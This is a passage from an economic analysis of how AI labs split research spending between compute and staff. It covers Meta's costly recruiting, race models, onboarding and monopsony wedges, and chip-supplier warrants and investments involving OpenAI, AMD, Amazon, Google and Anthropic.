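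Many of Meta's recruits soon left. Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month, and Pang moved there after about seven months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* reported that Zuckerberg moved some of Wang's responsibilities to other executives in early 2026. Wang still headed Meta's AI efforts that August, when Metz joined from OpenAI (Fried 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Five members of the original team at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, had gone to Meta by April, according to The Next Web (2026). One of them was Andrew Tulloch. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti 2026) reported his departure in September, a day after Meta announced its Muse models.

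Meta made 3 hires for every departure in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic, according to figures from the data firm Zeki published in Fortune (2026). Meta therefore had to recruit three people to gain two. Because people left so soon, the reported packages are a poor guide to what Meta spent. If Pang's $200 million was to be paid evenly over four years, seven months of work cost about $29 million. Shares that a recruit owns immediately raise first-year spending instead, because the company records the cost of several years' work in that year.

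### Why a race need not change the shares

Economists have studied races of this kind since Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's reformulation of it (1980). In both models, firms compete for a prize that goes to the first to make a discovery. The date of the discovery is random, but a firm that does more research is more likely to make it in any given year. Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start. When more rivals enter, each firm spends less, but the firms together do more research and the discovery comes sooner. Lee and Wilde's firms pay as they go until one of them wins, and each firm spends more when it has more rivals, so total research rises in their model too.

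These models have only one input, money, but it is easy to add compute and staff. Let P be the prize, i the interest rate, h(F) the lab's rate of discovery when its research effort is F, and a the combined rate of its rivals. In Lee and Wilde's version, the lab's expected profit is:

Π = [P × h(F) − rC − wL] / [i + h(F) + a]

The lab chooses C and L to make Π as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to each input to zero gives:

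(P − Π) × h′(F) × MPC = r

(P − Π) × h′(F) × MPL = w

Here h′(F) is the increase in the rate of discovery from one more unit of research effort. A lab that wins receives P but gives up its place in the race, which was worth Π, so it gains P − Π. This gain multiplied by h′(F) is the value of a unit of research effort, V in the wedge formulas. V appears in both equations, so dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves the least-cost condition.

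Suppose the prize is $100 billion and stronger rivals reduce the lab's expected profit from $40 billion to $20 billion. The net gain from winning rises from $60 billion to $80 billion, so additional research is worth a third more to the lab at the same level of effort. The lab then wants more of both compute and staff, and their spending shares stay the same, as they do when a lab with a fixed budget is given a larger one.

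A premium for fast delivery doesn't invalidate the method either. If a supplier charges 30% extra to install chips this quarter instead of next year, the lab will buy chips only as long as each adds enough research to justify the higher price. The accounts record that price, so the compute share still equals the elasticity. Kan and colleagues describe "tent" data centers that Meta designed to get compute running sooner, and what Meta paid for that speed is part of the price of its compute. The same applies to money paid to get a researcher to move now, including compensation for shares given up at the old employer, which *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* lists among the terms of Meta's offers.

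A rush distorts the shares when a lab can't get one of the inputs faster by paying more. For example, a lab with a constant compute elasticity of 0.7 might want to spend 70 on compute and 30 on staff. If it hires everyone it wants within weeks but can get only half the compute this year, it spends 35 on compute and 30 on staff, and its compute share is 54%. Another chip would be worth twice its price to the lab, so the compute wedge is 1. Adjusting for that wedge brings the share back to 70%.

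Meta's researchers may have been short of chips in late 2025, since hiring from rivals is quicker than building data centers. Meta's capital expenditures were $72 billion that year, and it later forecast $130–145 billion for 2026. These totals also cover computing for advertising and social media, so they are weak evidence of a shortage. Spending shares are distorted in the opposite direction when chips arrive before a lab can find people to use them.

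### The value of keeping an input from a rival

In the equations above, hiring someone has no effect on the rivals' rate of discovery, a. But a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Meta stops contributing to OpenAI's research. If each hire reduces the rivals' combined rate by δ, the condition for staff becomes:

(P − Π) × h′(F) × MPL + Π × δ = w

The first term is the value of the new employee's research to the lab. The second is the value of denying rivals that employee, because the lab loses its expected profit, Π, if a rival wins. The lab will therefore hire people whose research alone isn't worth their pay. If denial accounts for 40% of that pay, the staff wedge is −0.4, and staff's share of spending is higher than its output elasticity.

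The model also suggests that if a researcher would contribute equally to either lab's rate of discovery, denial accounts for Π/P of the pay, where Π is the lab's expected profit and P is the prize. This share might be 10% for a lab that is behind and 40% for the leader. The leader's share falls from 40% to 25% if the rival can replace half of what it loses by promoting someone else. Denial is worth more to labs that are ahead because they have more to lose. On this reasoning, denial probably made up a larger share of OpenAI's retention awards in 2025 than of Meta's offers, since Meta was behind.

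There is little evidence that Meta hired people to keep them from rivals. It concentrated on employees of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, but many of the most experienced researchers worked there. Pang came from Apple, which was not a leading AI developer. In June 2026, Meta hired the team of Virtue AI, a small security company, and let them go four months later, citing clashing work styles, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*. Meta would probably not have released them so soon if it had hired them mainly to deny them to rivals. Hiring people also keeps them from rivals only temporarily, since Pang and Knight both ended up at OpenAI.

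A lab can also buy or reserve computing capacity to keep it from a rival. This adds a denial term to the condition for compute and inflates the compute share. Denial works only while suppliers are sold out, because otherwise the rival can buy its chips elsewhere. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers say they care about access to computing power, so compute can also help a lab recruit. Chips bought partly for that purpose inflate the compute share as well. If denial made up the same fraction of spending on compute and on staff, the two wedges would be equal and the shares would be correct.

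### Correcting the staff share

A hypothetical lab spends $7 billion a year on research compute and $3 billion on research staff, so its recorded staff share is 30%. The staff spending consists of $1.2 billion for 16 people hired from rivals at $75 million each and $1.8 billion for its other researchers.

Suppose that 40% of each recruit's package, or $30 million, pays for keeping the recruit away from rivals. The lab then spends $480 million on this and $2,520 million on the research its staff do. Its corrected staff share is 2,520 / (2,520 + 7,000), or 26.5%. The table gives the share for other fractions, and for the case in which the same fraction of all the lab's pay goes to keeping staff from rivals, for example because the lab has to match rivals' offers to everyone.

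| Fraction of pay that buys denial | Staff share if only the 16 recruits' pay includes it | Staff share if all staff pay includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 10% | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| 40% | 26.5% | 20.5% |
| 70% | 23.6% | 11.4% |

With a constant staff elasticity of 0.30, ten times as much research labor would double research effort. At 0.265, it would multiply effort by 1.84, and at 0.205 by 1.60. So the correction is modest unless denial affects the pay of most staff.

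It also makes the gap between the commenter's guesses and the labs' budgets harder to explain. If a fifth of staff pay was spent on keeping people from rival labs, OpenAI's adjusted staff-to-compute ratio would fall from 0.35 to 0.28, and the gap would grow from a factor of 7 to 9.

The Scale deal may have had the opposite effect on Meta's accounts. Kan and colleagues argue that Meta invested just to hire Wang and the best people from one of Scale's research teams. Meta also received 49% of the company, so only part of the $14.3 billion can have paid for the people. If that part was $4 billion, spread over four years, Meta would have $1 billion a year in staff costs that its accounts record as an investment. Adding this to the uncorrected staff spending of the lab in the example would raise its staff share from 30% to 36%, a bigger change than the correction for denial at 40%.

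Retention payments can also raise a lab's staff share without changing the elasticity of staff. Suppose a lab spends 70% of its budget on compute and 30% on staff, and a rival's offers force it to raise everyone's pay by half. Its staff share rises to 39%, but it has the same people and the same chips, so the elasticity is unchanged and at least one of the two shares must differ from it. Researchers may previously have earned less than their research was worth, in which case the raise brought the share closer to the elasticity. Or the new pay may include a large premium for keeping researchers away from rivals, in which case the earlier share was the better estimate. Budget data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

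### Sourbut's explanation of high pay

Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI safety, thinks compute is the main constraint on AI development. High pay for researchers seems to count against this view, since it could mean that additional good researchers would add a lot, or that the best are many times more productive than the rest. Sourbut considers the second reading more natural because labs remain fairly small, but proposes another explanation.

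On this view, researchers differ only moderately in their judgment about which ideas to pursue, and adding more of them in parallel soon yields little, or even does harm if the newcomers have worse judgment. But a small advantage in research produces a large difference in profit, because the lab with the best model can charge a high margin until others match it and can win customers who stay. Labs therefore bid heavily for the few people whose good judgment is easy to recognize. Sourbut cites the sharp fall in the price of using AI models as evidence that these margins disappear quickly, but concedes that more efficient software would also lower prices. If Sourbut is right, automated researchers might speed up research much less than current pay suggests.

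Zuckerberg has made a similar point about team size. Describing TBD Lab, he said that a member who doesn't contribute has a "huge negative effect" (Fortune, 2025). He was talking about a team of about 50 people, so the remark is only weak evidence about a whole lab.

High pay for a few people is compatible with a low return to additional headcount. In the example above, assume that there is no denial and that the lab minimizes costs, with constant returns to scale. Each 1% of research effort is then worth $100 million to the lab, so a recruit who costs $75 million adds 0.75%. If the other staff are 1,200 researchers who cost $1.5 million each, one more of them adds 0.015%, and increasing their number by 10% adds only 1.8%. A recruit could justify the $75 million without extraordinary talent, by helping the lab use its $7,000 million of compute about 1% more effectively.

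Sourbut's argument doesn't explain why the lab would spend the $75 million on a person if chips would add more research. In the example, $75 million of extra compute also adds 0.75% to research effort. If the recruit added only 0.25%, chips would add three times as much research for the same money. A large reward for being ahead would make buying chips more attractive, because they would put the lab further ahead. Such rewards increase the value of both inputs. They raise the pay of the best researchers, whose number is fixed, and lead labs to buy more chips, which is consistent with Sourbut's observation that labs invest enormous sums in compute.

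Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, suggest that the pay might instead result from inflated company valuations. These too would raise the value of both inputs. They would affect the spending shares mainly because the accounts value employees' stock at the inflated price, while labs buy chips mostly with cash.

A large reward for being ahead could still favor researchers if their contributions are less certain than those of chips. Suppose the recruit has a one in ten chance of raising research effort by 7.5% and otherwise adds nothing. The average contribution is 0.75%, the same as from the chips. But if a 7.5% lead is worth 15 times as much as a 0.75% lead, the recruit is worth $112.5 million, compared with $75 million for the chips. If the lab paid the recruit that much, a third of the pay would be for the chance of a large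 lead, and the staff share of spending would overstate the output elasticity of staff. This holds only if hiring a researcher is riskier than buying compute, and large training runs can disappoint too, as Llama 4 did.

Even without any distortion, a forecaster should separate star researchers' pay from other staff pay. In the example, the 16 recruits account for 0.12 of the staff elasticity of 0.30, and the other researchers for 0.18. If AI systems could do the other researchers' work but not supply the recruits' judgment, a tenfold increase in that work would multiply research effort by about 1.5, instead of the 2 implied by the full elasticity of 0.30.

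## Rapid hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired thousands of people who never received offers like Meta's. Each lab's staff has grown two- to threefold a year since the end of 2022, and hiring that fast has costs that payroll does not record as hiring costs. If these costs keep a lab from hiring researchers whose work would be worth more than their pay, the staff wedge is positive and the compute share is too high.

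### Headcount since the end of 2022

The table's 2023 figures come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic's later figures come from its IPO prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI's later figures come from a Financial Times report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

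| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | – | 940 |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | – |
| 30 September 2026 | – | 5,300 |
| End of 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | – |

Anthropic's staff grew by an average factor of 3.0 a year over the whole period, and 2.7 a year after 2024. OpenAI's grew by a factor of 2.2 a year up to March 2026. OpenAI would have to hire about 12 people a day to reach 8,000 staff, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

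*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that headcount grew by a factor of 2.0 a year at OpenAI and 2.4 at Anthropic, mostly using counts from market research firms. Epoch AI's data, which rely on company statements and press reports, give factors of 1.7 and 3. The market research figures were probably much too high, since they put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees in 2025, while 4,500 were reported the following March. Whitfill and Wu also take their headcounts from a market research firm, PitchBook. An overcount that grew over time could bias their estimate of σ, though a constant one would not.

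These figures cover whole companies. For the staff counts in its *AI companies* database, Epoch AI looks for full-time permanent staff, and it warns that companies differ in which work they outsource. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers make up a constant fraction of each lab's employees, which looks doubtful for more recent years. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. They also counted 21 chip-development roles at OpenAI, or 3% of its listings, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. One listing can lead to ten hires or to none, and some engineering jobs support research too. Still, research staff have probably grown more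 slowly than the companies as a whole.

### Time spent on newcomers

In *Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor* (1962), Walter Oi pointed out that hiring a worker is partly an investment. The firm pays once to find and train the worker, then pays a wage for as long as the worker stays. It will hire only people whose work is worth more than their wage, because the difference has to repay the initial cost.

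At an AI lab, much of that initial cost is other people's time. Suppose a new researcher who costs $1 million a year works at half the normal rate for the first ten weeks, so the lab loses about $100,000 of work. It loses about another $100,000 because a senior colleague who costs $2 million a year spends two and a half weeks on interviews, explanations and checking the newcomer's code. The lab's accounts show both salaries but no hiring cost. If the lab wants to recover the $200,000 within a year, it will hire only researchers who add at least $1.2 million a year once trained, so the staff wedge is 0.2. If it can wait three years, the wedge is about 0.07. A lab racing its competitors is likely to want its money back sooner.

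However, the staff total already includes salaries paid during training. If the lab doubles its staff over a year, onboarding on these terms takes up about 14% of its payroll. The other 86% pays for research, which at a wedge of 0.2 is worth 103% of the recorded payroll. Onboarding alone would then hardly change the spending shares. It matters more when a lab has stopped growing quickly but still needs each recruit to repay the cost of training, or when the lab hires too few people because its senior staff have no time to train more.

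### Paying everyone more to hire one more

A lab may also have to raise the pay of its present staff to attract additional people. Let η be the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage increase in the number of researchers willing to work for the lab when it raises pay by 1%. If the lab pays L researchers w each, one more researcher costs it w plus the raise that everyone else receives, which is L × dw/dL. By the definition of η, dw/dL equals w / (ηL), so:

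marginal cost of a researcher = w × (1 + 1/η)

Economists call an employer in this position a monopsonist. If a lab must raise pay by 1% to attract 1% more researchers, η is 1 and each recruit costs twice the wage. If a 0.25% raise is enough, η is 4, each recruit costs 1.25 times the wage, and the staff wedge is 0.25.

Anthropic's accounts allow a crude estimate of η. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that the company's personnel expenses were $1,711 million in the third quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. If headcount rose 2.7-fold over that year, in line with its average since 2024, the expense per employee rose by about 30%, and η would be ln 2.7 / ln 1.3, or 3.8. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives Anthropic's 2025 headcount as 2,300. If headcount grew from that figure instead, it rose 2.3-fold, the expense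 per employee rose by 52%, and η would be about 2.

Both estimates could be quite inaccurate. Nearly two-thirds of the expense is stock, which can cost more just because the company's value has risen, and this makes η look lower than it is. Anthropic also became a more attractive employer, so it could have hired more people without raising pay, which makes η look higher than it is.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic has plenty of willing candidates. Fortune (2025) cited data from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 51% of requests at interviewing.io, an interview coaching company. But people who pay for interview coaching may not be the ones a lab most wants, and η may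 be high for ordinary engineers but low for experienced researchers.

Unvested stock options make it more expensive for rivals to hire from Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's stock options on 30 June 2026 were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise, and unvested options made up about $48 billion of this. An employee who leaves usually forfeits unvested options, so a rival has to offer enough to make up for them.

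The monopsony formula also assumes that a lab must pay equally good researchers the same. If it can offer one recruit more without raising anyone else's pay, the marginal cost of hiring that recruit is just their pay package, which the accounts record in full. OpenAI's awards to about a third of its workforce in 2025 suggest that higher offers to some people do raise other people's pay, although OpenAI made the awards to retain staff rather than recruit them.

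### Delays before recruits start

Some recruits can't start when the lab wants them to. Fortune reported that Anthropic's rivals were using strict non-compete terms to keep researchers, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year. California law voids most such terms, so they matter less for moves between San Francisco companies. Foreign recruits may need a visa, and the main American one for skilled workers, the H-1B, usually involves a spring lottery and a start date no earlier than October. Notice periods and security vetting can add weeks or months.

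Suppose a lab wants to double its research staff every year, but each new hire arrives three months late. It always has 16% fewer researchers than it wants. If it has all the chips it wants and the elasticities are constant, the staff wedge is 0.19, because the desired number of researchers is 1.19 times the actual number. The wedge is larger when chips are a poor substitute for people. It is 0.41 with a σ of 0.5, compared with 0.07 with Whitfill and Wu's baseline σ of 2.58.

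A lab that knows how many people it will need can avoid this shortage by making offers three months earlier. Delays therefore matter most after a surprise, such as an unexpectedly large investment or a promising new line of research. If a lab pays departing staff to stay at home during a non-compete period, its staff spending also includes salaries that pay for no research.

### What a wedge of 0.45 does to the estimate

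If the supply elasticity of researchers is 4, the last researcher hired costs a lab 25% more than their pay. Onboarding may add another 20% of pay, bringing the total to 1.45 times pay. OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share of spending was 59%. Multiplying salaries by 1.45 raises the staff cost to $1.015 billion, which would imply output elasticities of about 0.50 for both compute and staff, instead of 0.59 and 0.41. If the staff elasticity stayed constant, ten times as much research labor would multiply research effort by 3.2 instead of 2.6.

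The table applies the same onboarding cost with other supply elasticities, and also to OpenAI's adjusted share of 74%.

| Supply elasticity, η | Staff wedge | Implied compute elasticity from a 59% share | Implied compute elasticity from a 74% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply at current pay | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
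| 1 | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

These figures include the whole payroll as research spending. If 14% of payroll goes to onboarding, compute's 59% share of spending implies a compute elasticity of 0.53 instead of 0.50.

Even a wedge of 0.45 only reduces the gap between the commenter's guesses and OpenAI's adjusted budget from a factor of about 7 to about 5. Closing the gap with the same onboarding cost would require an η of about 0.17, which means a 10% raise would attract fewer than 2% more researchers. Labor supply does not seem that rigid for companies that double or triple in size every year.

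### Whether labs want more researchers

Labs already record some hiring costs, such as recruiters' fees and signing bonuses, as ordinary expenses. A forecaster who includes these in staff spending would count them twice by also adding them to the wedge. In a fast-growing lab, bonuses booked in the year of hiring may even inflate the staff share.

But accounts can also leave out pay. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion of accumulated expense for restricted stock units (promises of shares) if it had completed its listing on 30 June 2026. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of the year. That figure probably excludes the $2.9 billion, because companies usually record the expense of units that depend on a listing only once the listing happens.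 Some of the $2.9 billion may belong to earlier periods. If half of it was pay for work in those six months, the omission alone would create a staff wedge of 0.46 across the company, even if Anthropic had no difficulty hiring.

A lab may also keep its research staff small by choice. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Doubling a team from 10 to 20 people raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 45 to 190. The need for training creates a gap between the staff spending share and the staff elasticity, because a trained researcher is worth more than their pay. The need for coordination makes an additional researcher less useful even after training, so if a lab stops hiring for that reason, its staff share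 is small because its staff elasticity is low.

OpenAI's listings fit this explanation fairly well. It planned to add 3,500 people in nine months but was advertising only about 50 research roles. However, labs often approach well-known researchers directly, and the plan included research among the areas where most recruits would go.

AI tools might also have reduced the need to hire. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026 the value of Anthropic's own Claude use, at customer prices, overtook the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, equivalent to doubling every month. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives about the same growth rate for OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold from the end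 of 2024 to September 2026, while its quarterly revenue rose 86-fold, which the company attributes partly to Claude. But revenue is a poor measure of research, and customers might have bought far more from Anthropic even if its employees had never used Claude.

The effect of agents on the wedge depends on what they do. If an agent can do another researcher's work at lower cost, the lab has good reason not to hire, and the low staff share is correct. If agents need people to choose problems and judge results, each additional researcher becomes more valuable, and the wedge grows until the lab can hire enough of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe such a bottleneck, which could arise if AI systems lack research taste. Additional computing power for agents would then contribute less and less as it outgrew the human staff. Anthropic's continued hiring suggests that agents have not replaced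 people across the company, but the hiring figures don't separate researchers from salespeople. Using more agents also raises the compute share, even at a lab that has no trouble hiring, because agents run on chips.

### Telling a shortage from a low return

A manager could tell most directly whether a lab is short of researchers by estimating the shadow value of a fully trained researcher who could start tomorrow. If that value is well above what similar researchers cost, the lab is short of them. If the two are about equal, the lab has as many as it wants at that price.

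Job postings could help outsiders judge whether labs are short of researchers. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings, so it should be possible to measure how long research jobs stay open compared with sales jobs. California requires most employers to advertise a salary range, so the listings would also show whether labs are raising their salary offers, though not how much stock they add. Long vacancies and rising salaries would suggest a shortage, while few vacancies and steady salaries would suggest that hiring more researchers would add little. A sudden increase in supply, such as a rival closing a research group, would be more informative. A lab that was short of researchers would hire many of the group's members at about current pay, while a lab with little use for more would hire only a few.

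Records of team output could distinguish output lost to training newcomers from output lost to coordinating a larger team. Output per person will probably fall after a team grows. If it recovers once the newcomers are trained, hiring reduced it only temporarily, and the lab's accounts for that period understate what trained staff contribute. If it stays low, additional people add less than the average member even after training.

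A lab's spending shares might also change as its growth slows, because it would have fewer new staff to train and more time to find the people it wants. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* includes OpenAI projections from 2025 in which research and development takes about 45% of revenue in 2030. About $40 billion of that is not compute and seems to be mostly pay. If revenue were $200 billion, research compute would be $50 billion, or about 56% of research and development spending, compared with the adjusted 74% for 2024.

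We would expect a fall of that size if OpenAI were short of researchers in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease. But the fall could also reflect cheaper computing power or higher pay, and the projection may be out of date. It showed spending on research compute leveling off within a few years, whereas Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's total compute spending was still tripling every year.

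## Chip and cloud suppliers that invest in their customers

Deals with suppliers can inflate compute's share of a lab's spending by making chips cost the lab less than the invoiced price, just as hiring difficulties can inflate it by making researchers worth more to the lab than they are paid. In October 2025, the chip designer AMD agreed to sell OpenAI AI chips that draw up to 6 gigawatts of power, and gave it the right to buy about a tenth of AMD for almost nothing. Amazon and Google have together invested about $41 billion in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both. Critics call such arrangements circular deals because the same companies put cash into a lab and take it back out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). But these deals make compute cheaper only if the supplier gives the lab something in return for buying it.

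### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, describes a warrant that gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each until October 2030. OpenAI earns the first batch of shares when AMD has delivered the first gigawatt of chips, and it earns all of them only if it buys six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can use the warrant. OpenAI committed to buying only the first gigawatt, so the warrant can still influence whether it buys the other five.

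The filing calls the warrant a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement. For tax purposes, the two companies agreed to treat it as a discount on the chips, not as payment for services. It could otherwise look as if AMD was partly paying for engineering help, since OpenAI said in its announcement that the companies were sharing technical expertise. OpenAI earns the shares by buying chips, so they work much like a rebate, though the tax clause alone doesn't prove this.

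The size of the rebate depends on AMD's share price and the bill. The share price was near $165 when the companies announced the deal, according to finanzen.at's *AMD Has Promised OpenAI and Meta Up to 320 Million Shares* (2026), so 160 million shares were worth $26.4 billion. A warrant can't be worth more than the shares it covers, so this was the most it could be worth at that price, although OpenAI could expect the deal itself to raise the price. A summary of AMD's earnings call by VectorShift puts the potential revenue at well over $100 billion. On these figures, the rebate was worth at most 26% of the invoices at signing, and probably much less, because AMD's share price had to more than triple before OpenAI could earn the last batch of shares.

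AMD's shares first closed above $600 in September 2026, then fell. In *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock*, Scott (2026) put the full warrant's value at $72.6 billion as of 24 November, which implies a share price of about $454. The table shows the rebate if OpenAI earns every share. The higher bill assumes $30 billion per gigawatt. On a call about a similar deal with Meta, AMD (2026) gave only a rough forecast of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt".

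| AMD share price | Value of the full warrant ($ billion) | Rebate on a $100 billion bill | Rebate on a $180 billion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 | 26.4 | 26% | 15% |
| $454 | 72.6 | 73% | 40% |
| $600 | 96.0 | 96% | 53% |

OpenAI's choice of inputs depends on the rebate it expects when it places an order. For the gigawatt it ordered in 2025, the expected rebate was at most roughly the amount in the first row. For an order in late 2026, it could be far larger. If each gigawatt earned a sixth of the shares, the next one would bring OpenAI about $12 billion of stock at November's price. AMD redacted the vesting schedule, so outsiders don't know how many shares each gigawatt actually earns or whether September's prices met the last target.

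OpenAI's and AMD's accounts may not help much in measuring the discount on the chips. OpenAI may subtract the warrant's value from the cost of its chips, but contract totals in the press don't reflect that deduction. AMD (2026) reported that OpenAI had earned no shares by 27 June 2026. In the following quarter, AMD took a charge of about $1.1 billion for the OpenAI and Meta warrants, according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. aktiencheck's *AMD* (2026) describes this charge as a change in the fair value of what AMD owes, so the charge doesn't measure the discount on the chips AMD delivered that quarter.

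A lab can receive a rebate from a different company than the one it pays. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reserved 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity for six years from TensorWave, a cloud provider. The warrant allows purchases through approved third parties, but neither company has disclosed whether this capacity counts. If it does, OpenAI will pay TensorWave the full rent and receive its shares from AMD.

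### Correcting the compute share

Suppose a lab spends 70 on compute and 30 on staff before rebates, and its compute purchases earn it stock worth 20% of the compute invoice. The net cost of compute is then 56, and its share of spending is 56 / (56 + 30), or 65%. This is the same as applying a compute wedge of −0.2. The table repeats the calculation for other rebates and for OpenAI's adjusted share of 74%. The last column shows how ten times as much research labor would change research effort, assuming constant elasticities.

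| Rebate as a share of compute invoices | Corrected share, 70% invoiced | Corrected share, 74% invoiced | Effect of ten times the labor, 70% invoiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 74% | 2.0-fold |
| 10% | 68% | 72% | 2.1-fold |
| 20% | 65% | 69% | 2.2-fold |
| 30% | 62% | 67% | 2.4-fold |
| 50% | 54% | 59% | 2.9-fold |

The rebate in the table applies to all the lab's compute, but AMD supplies only part of OpenAI's. If a fifth of OpenAI's compute spending went to AMD and earned a 40% rebate, the average rebate would be 8%, and the corrected share would be 72% instead of 74%. The average could rise if more suppliers offered such terms. Business Standard reports that the chip startup Cerebras has also given OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion purchase commitment.

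Warrants can't explain the sevenfold gap between the commenter's guesses and OpenAI's 2024 budget, because AMD granted its warrant in 2025. If OpenAI had received rebates in 2024, they would have had to equal 86% of its compute spending to close the gap.

OpenAI can sell the AMD shares once it has them, subject to securities law, and spend the proceeds on salaries. The shares still lower the effective price of compute, because OpenAI has to buy chips to earn them. If AMD had given OpenAI the same shares with no purchase condition, OpenAI could have bought more compute and hired more staff, but an extra chip would have cost the full invoice price.

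### Amazon's and Google's money in Anthropic

Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached commercial milestones. In the same agreement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

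According to Hindustan Times' summary of Anthropic's October prospectus, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and could invest up to $15 billion more. The total of $33 billion matches the earlier figures, which suggests that Amazon had already paid about $5 billion of the conditional money. Google had invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets.

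These investments need not make compute cheaper. Suppose a cloud provider pays a lab $5 billion for new shares, and the lab spends all of it on renting the provider's chips. The provider gets its cash back, but it also now owns shares that the lab could have sold to someone else to pay researchers. If those shares are worth $5 billion, the compute cost the lab the full $5 billion it was invoiced. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI and Microsoft, its investor and largest cloud supplier. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors.

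The invoice misstates what a lab paid for compute if the compute deal leads the provider to pay more or less for the lab's shares than they are worth. If the provider pays $5 billion for shares worth only $4 billion, and the lab buys $5 billion of compute, the lab has in effect received a 20% rebate. If the shares are worth $6 billion, the lab has paid $1 billion more for its compute than the invoice shows, and the share of its spending attributed to compute is too low. A forecaster could check this by comparing the provider's price for the shares with what investors who sell no compute paid at about the same time.

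Later gains are a poor guide to whether the original price was fair, because investors with no chips to rent out also gained when Anthropic's value rose. Fortune (2026) estimated that Amazon's stake was worth $135–160 billion at Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic recorded a $72.4 billion loss in the first half of 2026, mainly because its rising valuation made its convertible notes and similar instruments more valuable to their holders.

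Amazon's credit facility is tied more closely to compute. Anthropic can borrow more as Amazon delivers the computing capacity it has promised, as capefearadvisors found in Amazon's report for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic draws on the facility by issuing convertible notes or, after going public, common stock, and the facility expires 30 months after the listing. Unlike OpenAI with its warrant, Anthropic has to repay the money or give up shares, so the discount is only the amount by which Amazon's terms are better than other lenders'. If Anthropic borrowed $20 billion for three years at three percentage points below the market rate, it would save $1.8 billion, or less than 2% of the $100 billion it will spend on Amazon's cloud.

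In July 2026, AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of chips and to invest up to $5 billion in it (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). If AMD pays a fair price for its stake, Anthropic gets no rebate. OpenAI could then be paying less than Anthropic for the same chips even if their invoices were identical, and only OpenAI's compute share would need correcting.

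### Money that can buy only compute

Anthropic can't spend some of the capital behind its compute on salaries. In a deal called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips that Google designed and rent them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. In October 2026, Broadcom announced another such deal, worth $63 billion. This kind of finance is available only for compute, because lenders can repossess chips if a borrower fails to pay, while spending on salaries leaves them nothing to repossess.

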